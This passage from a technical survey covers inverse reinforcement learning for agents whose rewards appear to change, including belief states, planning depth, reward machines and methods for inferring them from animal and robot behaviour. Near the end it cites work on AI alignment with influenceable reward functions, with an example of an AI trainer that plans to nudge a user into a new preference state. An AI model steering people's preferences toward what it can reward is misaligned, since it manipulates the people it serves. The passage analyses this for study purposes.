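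Knowledge is a stock too, and Stigler and Becker use it to explain habits. A shopper who buys one unit of a good at a time can find a cheap shop by searching, at a cost $C$, but the price $p$ at that shop then creeps up relative to the market at a rate $\delta$ per purchase. The cheapest plan is to search again after about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. If a search costs $10, the good costs $5 and the price creeps up by 1 percent per purchase, $r$ is 20. The shopper buys from one shop 20 times and may then suddenly move to another. Someone who recorded only the shops would see a loyal customer whose preference changed overnight.

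If deciding takes effort for a mouse, the same reasoning might explain why hungry and thirsty mice chose one spout about 16 times in a row. It explains the timing of their switches less well, because the shopper searches on a schedule, whereas Richman and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations in brain activity make a mouse switch.

### What the agent believes

Stigler and Becker remark that berries are not food to someone who does not know whether they are poisonous. A change in belief can therefore look like a change in taste. To model this, researchers use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent does not see the state $s_t$ but receives observations $o_t$ that depend on it. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the agent's belief as the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done so far:

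$$b_t = p(s_t\,|\,o_{1:t},a_{1:t})$$

The agent can then treat its belief as part of an augmented state and plan as usual. Suppose a working water port gives a drink on two pokes out of three and a broken one never does. A mouse that starts out 90 percent sure the port works will be 75 percent sure after one dry poke, 50 percent after two and 25 percent after three. The chance that the next poke brings water is two thirds of the mouse's confidence, so it falls from 0.60 to 0.50, 0.33 and then 0.17. If a drink has a reward of 1 and each poke has a penalty of 0.2, a mouse that looks one poke ahead gives up after the third dry poke. An observer who knows the port works sees a thirsty mouse appear to lose interest in water, although neither its reward nor its thirst has changed.

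*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats animals as making the best choices they can under assumptions about the world that may be wrong. The method infers these assumptions from an animal's behavior, along with the animal's changing beliefs and its subjective rewards and costs. Ordinary IRL infers only the rewards and takes the agent's knowledge of the world as given.

Inferring beliefs and rewards together is harder, because a different belief can have the same effect as a different reward. A mouse that gave up after two dry pokes might have been only 75 percent sure of the port at first, or it might find each poke more tiring, with a penalty of 0.35. Analysts can separate the two if they already know one of them. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effect of serving in different directions. Anderson and colleagues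 could do this because they could safely assume that the server wants to win the game.

### Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning

The agent may also be uncertain about its own reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before finding out they like thrillers best. An observer who sees only the choices might think this person's taste had changed. In the paper's model, the true reward is fixed and the person, called the learner, discovers it by experience. The paper examines whether a predictor who sees the choices, but not how much the learner enjoyed each film, can find the reward too.

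How much a predictor can learn about the reward depends on how the learner behaves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost by not always taking the best action shrinks toward zero. The predictor can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the one the learner took last, but it cannot learn how good the other actions are. For example, a learner who only ever watches thrillers may like only thrillers or may like every genre equally. Both rewards fit the choices, so any estimate will be wrong by a fixed amount for at least one of them, however long the predictor observes the learner.

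They then assume a softmax learner that chooses according to its current estimate of the reward and steadily improves that estimate. The learner keeps trying every action, so the predictor can count how often each one has been chosen and take logarithms, as in ordinary IRL. If 100 films include 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 horror films, and $\lambda$ is 1, then thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than horror films. The learner's early experiments distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the predictor's total error grows at almost the same rate, so its average error shrinks toward zero. This guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action at least once, which could take a long time with a large catalog.

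If the learner moves between states, the method recovers only the differences in $Q$ between actions, so the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described remains. The results are all theorems, with no experiments, and assume the true reward never changes. Someone whose taste changed from comedies to thrillers could leave the same 60, 30 and 10. The counting method ignores the order of the films, so it would return a blend of the old and new tastes.

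### One reward with a changing depth of planning

People also differ from moment to moment in how far ahead they think. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, keep the reward fixed and let the depth of planning depend on the state. They train several policies on one shared reward. The policy for depth $h$ learns from the rewards it collects over the next $h$ steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network then gives each policy a weight that depends on the current state:

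$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_h p(h|s)\,\pi^h(a|s)$$

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road with traffic, and the depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, and the depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers tested the models on episodes not used for fitting. The table shows the share of steps at which the participant took the model's most probable action, and the held-out log-likelihood, which is the average log probability the model gave to the participant's action. Higher is better for both.

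| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: log-likelihood | Highway: accuracy | Highway: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, standard planning | 54.9% | −15.67 | 62.9% | −4.42 |
| One reward, mix of depths fixed within an episode | 61.7% | −1.66 | 67.5% | −1.74 |
| One reward, mix of depths varies with the state | 64.7% | −1.58 | 71.8% | −1.51 |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9% | −0.95 | 79.4% | −0.62 |

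Letting the depth vary with the state improved the predictions in both tasks. The comparison with a mix that stays fixed within an episode is the most informative, because it uses the same policies and the same number of parameters. The comparison with standard planning exaggerates the gain. Giving all five actions the same probability would score −1.61, so the standard model scores far worse than guessing, presumably because it is often very confident and wrong. Averaging several policies makes a model less confident, which would raise its score even if people always planned equally far ahead.

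The learned reward suggests how one goal can produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of two goals. In the crossing task, it favored stepping forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road zone and distance to the nearest car, yet participants stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of them. On Kim and colleagues' account, a pedestrian who stops for a car wants the same thing throughout and waits because of what would happen next, not because they have switched from wanting to cross to wanting to be safe.

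These results do not rule out a switching reward, because none of the compared models had more than one reward function. The formula for the mixture would be the same if the policies differed in their rewards instead of their depths. The weights also depend only on the recorded state, so by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, some single reward with standard planning would produce exactly the same choices, even though the standard method did not find it.

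Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depth with questionnaire scores to look for outside evidence that it is real. In the crossing task, more anxious people varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer significant after controlling for task score. In the highway task, more impulsive people increased their depth more when they came close to another car (a correlation of 0.42 with the same control). However, this measure of depth was only weakly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start. As a more direct test, they suggest changing how far ahead participants can think, for example by putting them under time pressure, and checking whether the inferred depth changes too.

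## The view that the reward depends on history, and reward machines

Thirst, skill and beliefs describe the agent as it is now, even if nobody records them. A goal can also refer to the past. Suppose a night guard has to check room A and then room B. Entering B completes the round only if the guard has already been in A. The guard wants the same thing all night, but if the recorded state is only the guard's location, the reward for entering B depends on history.

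A goal such as "water only on arrival" has the same structure. If the reward depends only on where the mouse is, the port is worth as much in the tenth second as in the first, so the mouse should go there and stay. A reward that depends on the last two places can give 1 for reaching the port from the corridor and 0 for remaining there. The mouse then has a reason to leave, but only briefly, because it can step out and straight back in for another reward. To send the mouse on a longer trip, the reward has to depend on more of the past.

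### A task that no Markovian reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can give an agent by choosing a Markovian reward. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. For a mouse, this could mean passing two junctions over and over and turning left at one and right at the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the turns don't affect where the mouse goes next. Let $x$ be the extra reward for turning left instead of right at the first junction, and $y$ the extra reward for turning left at the second. Compared with turning right at both, one lap is worth:

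| Policy | Extra value per lap | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | $x+\gamma y$ | No |
| Left, right | $x$ | Yes |
| Right, left | $\gamma y$ | Yes |
| Right, right | $0$ | No |

The two acceptable policies have a combined value of $x+\gamma y$, and so do the other two. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest value, the other two must tie with them, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. With a Markovian reward, the best turn at one junction never depends on the turn made at the other, but the task depends on the combination of turns.

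Always moving in the same direction on a grid is another such task, because no Markovian reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all the others. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

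An observer usually watches a single policy, though, which is much easier to explain. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markovian reward. For a mouse that always turns left and then right, the reward can favor left at the first junction and right at the second.

The difficulty arises with a mouse that goes left-right on half of its laps and right-left on the other half. An observer who records only location sees it turn left half the time at each junction. A constant reward reproduces these frequencies exactly, but also predicts that the mouse will go left-left on a quarter of its laps, which never happens. A switching-reward model can explain the behavior by switching at random between two modes from lap to lap, and a history-dependent reward can explain it by giving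 1 for any turn that differs from the previous one. The labyrinth mice's tendency to alternate left and right turns is a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Whether the fault lies in the preferences or in the state

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, respond to this counterexample. Abel and Dabney are among the co-authors. They start from preferences over histories instead of policies. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and one can always define the reward for a further step $t$ as the utility it adds:

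$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

For the guard, a history has utility 1 if it contains a visit to A followed by a visit to B, and 0 otherwise. Entering B therefore gives a reward of 1 after a visit to A and 0 before it. A reward defined this way may depend on the entire history, which an agent with limited memory cannot store.

A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom. Stated in terms of utility, it requires that for any first step $t$ and any two continuations $A$ and $B$,

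$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. A first step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, or erase it, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markovian reward with such a discount represents them.

The alternating task breaks the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be a right turn at the second junction and $B$ a left turn. After a left turn at the first junction, $A$ is better, and after a right turn, $B$ is better, so one of the two first steps would need a negative discount. On this analysis, the problem is in the preferences. But Bowling and colleagues also mention later work by Abel and others in which a simple procedure for constructing a state resolves the example. If the state includes the last turn,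 a Markovian reward can give 1 to a right turn after a left or a left turn after a right, and 0 to a turn that repeats the last one.

For an observer, the axiom tests the recorded state as much as the agent. Wanting to alternate is coherent, and it looks faulty only when the recorded state leaves out the last turn. This defense does not work for every counterexample. In another of Abel and colleagues' cases, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject that preference because both policies lead to the same histories. Memory would not help there, but no observer could tell the policies apart either.

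Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove three limits on Markovian rewards:

- A Markovian reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It cannot express the goal of maximizing whichever of two totals is smaller, such as food and water.
- If $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order can differ only by rescaling and shifting their totals. It is therefore impossible to add risk aversion by bending the total into a curve, as economists do with money.
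- A goal about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the start, has a matching Markovian reward in any one environment, but no single reward matches it in all of them.

The first two limits are about memory. A gambler's next bet may depend on the winnings so far, and an animal that wants to maximize the smaller of its food and water totals should take whichever it has had less of. An observer who did not record the animal's totals might think it keeps changing its mind about food and water.

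### Memory in the reward and memory in the policy

Choices that depend on the past do not prove that the reward does. If the state is complete and the reward is Markovian, an optimal agent needs no memory, but a real mouse may also have habits. A simple model of habit adds a push $b$ to the softmax policy, where $a^-$ is the previous action:

$$\pi(a|s,a^-) \propto \exp\{[\,Q(s,a)+b(a,a^-)\,]/\lambda\}$$

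Here the Bellman equation for $Q$ does not include $b$. The push changes what the mouse does now, but the mouse does not value it or plan for it. If alternating turns were rewarding, $b$ would be part of the reward, and the mouse would plan ahead to collect it.

Suppose two equally long routes lead to the same junction, where water worth 1 lies to the right. One route begins with a left turn and the other with a right turn, and there are no other turns on the way. A mouse that gets an extra reward of 0.2 for alternating should begin with the left turn, because the right turn at the junction will then count as an alternation. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and we ignore discounting, it will take this route about 88 percent of the time. A mouse with only a habit of alternating has no reason to prefer either route, so it will take each half the time. At the junction, both mice turn right more readily after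 a left turn.

Ke and colleagues describe their model as the first in IRL to let both the policy and the reward depend on history. In the labyrinth, the evidence for habit is reasonably good, because thirsty mice and mice with plenty of water had nearly the same turning biases. But a reward for covering new ground could also be the same in both groups.

### Rewards over a fixed window

The most direct way to give a reward some memory is the fixed window that Ke and colleagues use, which covers the last $L$ states:

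$$r_t = r(s_{t-L+1},\dots,s_{t-1},s_t,a_t)$$

With $L=1$ this is an ordinary Markovian reward. With $L=2$ it can express "water only on arrival".

The drawback is that the number of augmented states grows quickly with $L$, since each run of $L$ states counts as one. The labyrinth has 127 places, so there are $127^2$, or 16,129, augmented states for $L=2$, about two million for $L=3$, and about 260 million for $L=4$. Most of these runs cannot occur, because a mouse can only stay where it is or move to a neighboring place. Only 379 pairs and 1,257 triples are possible. The number still multiplies with every further step, a growth researchers call the curse of history, and there is correspondingly less data for each run.

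A window also leaves out everything older than $L$ steps. A window of two places, for example, contains very little information about the port's 90-second time-out. The analyst does not have to choose $L$ in the model of Sheng and colleagues, which learns how much of the past matters. If the guard can spend any amount of time in the hallway between A and B, no window is long enough, because the visit to A will sometimes have dropped out of it before the guard enters B. Yet the guard has to remember only whether the visit to A has happened.

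### Reward machines

A reward machine stores facts of this kind and discards the rest of the history. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a way to specify tasks for artificial agents. It has five parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = (U,\;u_I,\;E,\;\delta_u,\;\delta_r)$$

$U$ is a finite set of nodes, and $u_I$ is the starting node. $E$ is a set of events, such as "in room A". The transition function $\delta_u(u,e)$ gives the next node when event $e$ happens at node $u$, and the output function $\delta_r(u,e)$ gives the reward. A labeling function $\ell(s)$ assigns an event to each state of the world. In the version used here, $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ are deterministic, so the past events determine the current node.

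The guard needs a machine with two nodes. The machine stays at the starting node until the guard enters A, then moves to the second node. It stays there for any number of steps until the guard enters B, which gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine back to the start.

To plan with a reward machine, the agent treats the node as part of the state. The result is a product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$:

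$$p'(s',u'|s,u,a) = p(s'|s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\,u'=\delta_u(u,\ell(s'))\,], \qquad r'(s,u,a,s',u') = \delta_r(u,\ell(s'))$$

The world moves as before, and the machine moves according to the event at the new state. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) puts it, the reward becomes Markovian over the joint space of world states and machine states, so standard learning algorithms apply. The Bellman equation becomes

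$$Q(s,u,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,\delta_r(u,\ell(s')) + \gamma\,V(s',\,\delta_u(u,\ell(s')))\,\big]$$

In this equation, the future value $V$ depends on the next node. Unlike an agent in the switching-reward models described earlier, an agent with a reward machine therefore takes into account that entering A will change what is rewarded next, and enters A for that reason.

### Patrolling four rooms

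Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, illustrate this with a robot that has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, again and again. The world is a 4 × 4 grid, divided into the four rooms. The robot can move in four directions and sometimes slips into a neighboring cell. The machine has four nodes:

| Node | Event it waits for | Next node | Reward |
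|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | C | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ | D | $u_0$ | 1 |

Any other event leaves the node unchanged and gives no reward. If the robot spends three steps in A, one in B and one in C, the events are AAABC and the machine is at $u_3$. The robot will now head for D. If it slips back into B on the way, it will still head for D, although it headed for C the last time it was there.

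An observer who recorded only the robot's location would see it leave the same cell in different directions at different times and might conclude that its goal kept changing. A switching-reward model would describe four modes, each with a reward for a different room. The reward machine describes one task, with a single reward for completing the round. The robot gets no reward for entering A, B and C, but it enters them because doing so brings it closer to the reward at D.

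The product MDP has only $16 \times 4 = 64$ states. A window of four cells would have $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possible runs and would still fail whenever a round took more than four steps.

However, a machine's usefulness depends on its events. The two-node machine for the labyrinth port works only if one of its events is the end of the time-out. A machine that reads only the mouse's location never receives that event, so it would need a long chain of nodes, one for each time step, to count the 90 seconds.

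### Inferring the machine from behavior alone

Finding a reward machine is easier when the rewards are visible. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, look for conflicts, which are pairs of occasions when the same action in the same state led to the same next state but gave a different reward. The machine must have been at different nodes on the two occasions or moved to different ones. They search for a two-node machine that resolves every conflict, and if none exists, they add a node and search again.

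Nobody can see a mouse's rewards, so Shehab and colleagues look for conflicts in its behavior instead. They assume that the observer can see the states and events, but neither the rewards nor the nodes. The agent's actual policy $\pi(a|s,u)$ depends on the hidden node. The observer can describe the same behavior with a *prefix tree policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state after each possible sequence of events $\sigma$:

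$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a|s,\sigma) = \pi(a\,|\,s,\;\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma))$$

Here $\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches from the start after the whole sequence. The method depends on a lemma that follows directly from this equation:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a|s,\sigma) \neq \pi_{\text{PTP}}(a|s,\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; \delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma) \neq \delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma')$$

If the agent behaves differently in the same state after two event histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the patrol example, the robot in a particular cell of room B heads for C after the events AB but for D after ABCB, so AB and ABCB must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

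They then look for the smallest machine that is consistent with all the negative examples. With four nodes and four events there are $4^{16}$, or about four billion, possible transition functions, so they turn the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. The variable $b_{ikj}$ is true if event $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$. One set of conditions requires each event to lead from each node to exactly one node, and another requires the two histories in every negative example to end at different nodes. The program starts with one node and adds another whenever the conditions have no solution. They then find the rewards with ordinary IRL on the product MDP.

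An optional condition suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place. Under this condition, an event that moves the machine into a node cannot also move it out. The event sequences AAABC and ABC then lead to the same node, so the program can ignore the longer one. In the patrol task, the condition reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264.

### How much history is enough

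An agent might reveal part of its task only after a very long history. Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer can stop at event sequences of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

A follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), gives a clear version of the argument. The true machine and the inferred one run side by side. At any moment, the situation consists of the agent's state and the current node of each machine, so there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ different situations. If a longer history exposes an error in the inferred machine, it must pass through some situation twice, and cutting out everything in between doesn't change where either machine ends up. Repeating this gives a history within the limit that exposes the same error.

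For the patrol task, the limit is $16\times 4^2 = 256$ events, but sequences of up to six were enough in practice. The program found six solutions, all of which were the true machine with its nodes named in a different order. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the robot took longer to reach each node, and they used sequences of up to nine events.

The guarantee covers finding a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, but not the true machine itself. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies look the same to someone who sees states and events. For a machine with one node, the remaining ambiguity is the one that Cao and colleagues described for ordinary rewards, but with more nodes, the structure of the task can also be ambiguous.

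In one of Shehab and colleagues' examples, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it first passes through a forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and no further reward. In both cases its later actions make no difference to its reward, so it moves the blocks at random. The true reward machine has four nodes, but the program found a consistent one with three, because success and failure lead to the same behavior. When they allowed four nodes with histories of the same length, they got more than 1,000 solutions.

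The follow-up paper drops the assumption that the observer knows which states count as which events, so the program has to infer that each room is a unit as well as the order of the rooms. It still recovers the patrol machine, up to the names of nodes and events, but histories of up to nine steps give 414 million negative examples, which take up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the program choose which histories to query. It picks pairs of histories that lead to the same node in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different nodes in the other half, so that each answer can eliminate many candidates. This cut the number of negative examples to 292,000 and halved the total running time. Such queries are possible with a robot whose policy is available, but with a mouse, each one would require getting the animal to take a particular route many times to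 see what it does next.

### From exact probabilities to recorded behavior

The theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities exactly. With real recordings, the observer must estimate them by counting, and two estimates will almost always differ a little by chance. If every difference counted as a negative example, the program would need far too many nodes.

Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a negative example only if the difference is large compared with the likely error. Let $d$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of estimated probabilities, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the number of visits to the state after each history. They accept the pair if

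$$(2^{|A|}-2)\left(e^{-n_1 d^2/8}+e^{-n_2 d^2/8}\right) \le \alpha$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the analyst chooses.

The test needs a lot of data. Suppose a mouse at a junction has four possible actions and $\alpha$ is 0.001. If it turns toward the water 80 percent of the time after one history and 50 percent after another, and otherwise turns the opposite way, the observer needs 228 visits to that junction after each history. Even if the mouse never takes the same action after both histories, the observer needs 21 visits after each.

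Some false negative examples still get through, and they can make the SAT problem unsatisfiable. Shehab and colleagues tested this with a million simulated trajectories of a robotic arm that touched a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, about 28 of the 1,472 negative examples (1.9 percent) were false, and no machine satisfied all the conditions. They then used weighted MAX-SAT, which still requires a well-formed machine but satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of requiring all of them. It found two machines, not counting renamed copies, and the same two remained when the researchers removed the false examples by hand.

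Shehab and colleagues trained this robotic arm with a reward for being close to the active target, and changed the active target as soon as the arm reached it. The arm therefore planned only for its current target, as a switching-reward agent with no reward machine. The program still described it with a reward machine, because the events determined every switch.

They also note that they assume the agent is optimal only when they compute the rewards, not when they search for nodes. If turns were among the events, a mouse that habitually alternates turns would therefore also produce negative examples, and the program would find nodes for them. So the nodes represent memory in the behavior, and the analyst decides whether to attribute that memory to the reward.

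Shehab and colleagues applied the method to 200 trips by the thirsty labyrinth mice, each 22 steps long. They used three events, "at the water port", "at home" and "anywhere else", and allowed at most two nodes. The program found a single machine with two nodes. They consider it consistent with mice first going to the port to drink and then exploring or returning home. Zhu and colleagues had interpreted the same kind of behavior as a switch from a "thirsty" intention to a "tired" one. Because of the two-node limit, the result cannot show whether two nodes are enough. The trips contain only 4,400 steps, spread over 127 places, so the test for negative examples could detect only large effects of history.

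### A Bayesian method

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, handle noisy behavior differently. They cite earlier work in which agents often earned no reward at all after learning such tasks from IRL without memory. Instead of asking which machines are logically possible, they calculate how probable each machine makes the observed actions:

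$$P(D|\mathcal{R}) \propto \prod_i \frac{\exp\{Q_{\mathcal{R}}(s_i,\sigma_i,a_i)/\lambda\}}{\sum_a \exp\{Q_{\mathcal{R}}(s_i,\sigma_i,a)/\lambda\}}$$

Each observation in the data $D$ includes the event history $\sigma_i$ as well as the state and action. For any candidate machine, the history determines which node the machine is in, and solving the product MDP gives the value $Q_{\mathcal{R}}$ of each action. Observing an action with a low value under a machine makes that machine less probable but does not rule it out, whereas a false negative example can rule out a machine in SAT.

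Topper and colleagues combine this with a prior that favors simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the node unchanged. In ordinary Bayesian IRL, researchers often average many plausible rewards, but it is unclear what the average of two machines would be. Topper and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing to search for the single most probable machine. The program starts with a random machine, changes a few of its transitions and rewards at random, and keeps the new version if it is more probable. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a less probable version, but less and less often. The analyst has to supply the number of nodes and the possible reward values.

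The researchers tested the method on three gridworlds with noisy demonstrators. In one, the agent has to reach a charging station while avoiding lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off with a towel first. In another, it has to bring coffee to an office without touching the decorations. The third has two coffee machines, and strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. After inferring a reward machine, the researchers trained a new agent on it and measured the true reward the agent earned per episode.

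| Task | Nodes | Demonstrator's reward | New agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging station | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong or weak coffee | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent did at least as well as the demonstrator each time. It did better in both coffee tasks because it fully optimized the inferred reward, while the demonstrator made mistakes. The inferred machines must therefore have captured what mattered for acting well in these gridworlds, but they may not be the true machines, since any policy-equivalent machine would have scored the same.

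### What happens if the reward really switches at random

The lemma of Shehab and colleagues is valid for an agent with one fixed, deterministic reward machine. If an agent's reward switches at random, the same event history can end in different modes, and the observed probabilities are a mixture:

$$\pi(a|s,\sigma) = \sum_z P(z|s,\sigma)\,\pi_z(a|s)$$

Suppose a mouse starts in water mode and waits in a small chamber before a door opens onto a junction. At each step of the wait, it has a 10 percent chance of changing to home mode, and it never changes back. It turns toward the water 90 percent of the time in water mode and 10 percent of the time in home mode. Across many trials, a mouse that has waited $k$ steps turns toward the water with probability $0.1+0.8\times 0.9^k$. This is 82 percent after one step, 57 percent after five and 38 percent after ten.

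Every length of wait gives a different probability, so by the lemma every length needs its own node, and no machine with a finite number of nodes can fit them all. If the analyst also assumes that repeating an event never changes the node, no machine of any size can. With limited data, only the larger differences would pass the test for negative examples. The program might then return a machine with a few nodes, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mouse wants water after a short wait and home after a long one, when the longer wait only gave the mouse more chances to switch.

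Sometimes the lemma also doesn't apply to a random switch at all. Suppose the mouse that goes left-right on some laps and right-left on others picks one at random before each lap. If the turns are not among the events, it turns left half the time at each junction after every event history, so there are no negative examples and the program returns a single node with a constant reward. If the turns are among the events, the program recovers the rule that the mouse turns right after left and left after right, but the random choice at the start of each lap looks like ordinary noise.

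An analyst can check for this by comparing choices within a trip. If a reward machine is correct, once we know the agent's state and event history, its earlier choices don't help us predict its next one. A hidden mode that lasts for several steps makes those choices cluster. The prefix tree policy cannot reveal these clusters because it averages over all trips with the same event history.

Finding several nodes also doesn't tell us what the agent is remembering. In their follow-up paper, Shehab and colleagues distinguish between memory that an agent needs because it cannot see the whole state and memory that it needs because its task has stages. Their method is for the second kind, but the lemma applies to both. The mouse from earlier gives up on a water port after three dry pokes because it has become fairly sure that the port is broken. If dry pokes are among the events, a reward machine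 that counts them can reproduce this behavior exactly by making a fourth poke unrewarding, even though the count affected only the mouse's beliefs and not its reward.

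## When the accounts are the same model, and whether the agent plans for its own changes

Just as a count of dry pokes can stand in for a belief, a mode can become part of the state. Take any switching-reward model, treat the pair $(s,z)$ of recorded state and mode as the state, and define a single reward function on it:

$$r((s,z),a) = r_z(s,a)$$

This function never changes, and only $z$ switches, with the same probabilities as before. On the switching account, a mouse with a water mode and a home mode has two reward functions. After the rewriting, it has one, which rewards being at the port when $z$ is "water" and being in the cage when $z$ is "home". Both accounts give the mouse the same reward at every moment. Thirst in a homeostatic model and the node of a reward machine enter the state in the same way as $z$, but they change by different rules.

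In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss this rewriting for people whose preferences change while an AI system assists them. They give each person a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The state can include $\theta$, they say, but this doesn't settle which of the person's preferences the AI should serve. They find it debatable whether someone who doesn't want breakfast right after eating it has a new reward function. Under their working definition, the answer depends on the method used to learn the reward. If the method cannot separate satiety from preference, satiety will show up as a change of reward.

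### Two Bellman equations

The rewriting leaves the rewards alone, but it can change how the agent plans. In the usual switching model, each mode has its own Bellman equation, in which the future is worth $\gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_z(s')$, as if the mode would never end. Ke and colleagues, for example, solve the softmax version of this equation separately for each mode's reward. An agent that plans over the augmented state instead averages over the modes it might be in next:

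$$Q(s,z,a) = r_z(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{z'} p(s'|s,a)\,T(z'|z,s)\,V(s',z')$$

The two equations are identical if modes never change, because $T$ then gives all its probability to the current mode. They are also identical if $\gamma$ is 0, because future rewards then have no weight. Even when the equations differ, both lead to the same choices if the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, because future rewards then add the same amount to the value of every action.

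To plan over modes, an agent must know something about how they change. Nguyen and colleagues assumed their driver did not know this. An agent that does can prepare for a mode or try to bring one about. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. A nudge energizes her, after which another nudge is worth 100. Three nudges in a row are worth $-100+100+100=100$, while being left alone three times is worth 30. A planner that has Diana's mode in the state and looks three steps ahead will start nudging. A planner that uses only her tired reward will never nudge her, because it counts every nudge as −100. The sums would be the same if Diana were deciding for herself whether to get up.

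### Some fixed reward always fits

Since the two agents plan differently, one might hope to rule out a fixed reward by showing that an agent does not plan for its own changes. This doesn't work, because a suitable fixed reward can make a planner behave exactly like an agent that never looks beyond its current mode. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the logarithm of the policy works as a reward for any policy that gives every action some chance. With the mode in the state and a softmax temperature of 1, this log-policy reward is

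$$r((s,z),a) = \log \pi_z(a|s)$$

To check that this works, guess that every augmented state has a value of 0. The future then adds nothing, so $Q(s,z,a)=\log\pi_z(a|s)$. The value of the state is the smoothed maximum of these numbers:

$$V(s,z) = \log\sum_a \exp\{\log\pi_z(a|s)\} = \log\sum_a \pi_z(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$$

This confirms the guess, and the planner takes each action with probability $\exp\{Q(s,z,a)-V(s,z)\}=\pi_z(a|s)$, which doesn't depend on the discount factor or the switching probabilities. For example, if a mouse in water mode turns left nine times in ten, the reward is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, however soon the mode will change. The planner looks ahead, but all futures have the same value, so it has no reason to prepare for a change of mode.

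A different fixed reward shows more clearly what the planner has to ignore. If we apply the same theorem with the switching agent's own values $V_z(s)$ as the value function, the reward becomes

$$r((s,z),a) = r_z(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\Big[V_z(s') - \sum_{z'}T(z'|z,s)\,V_{z'}(s')\Big]$$

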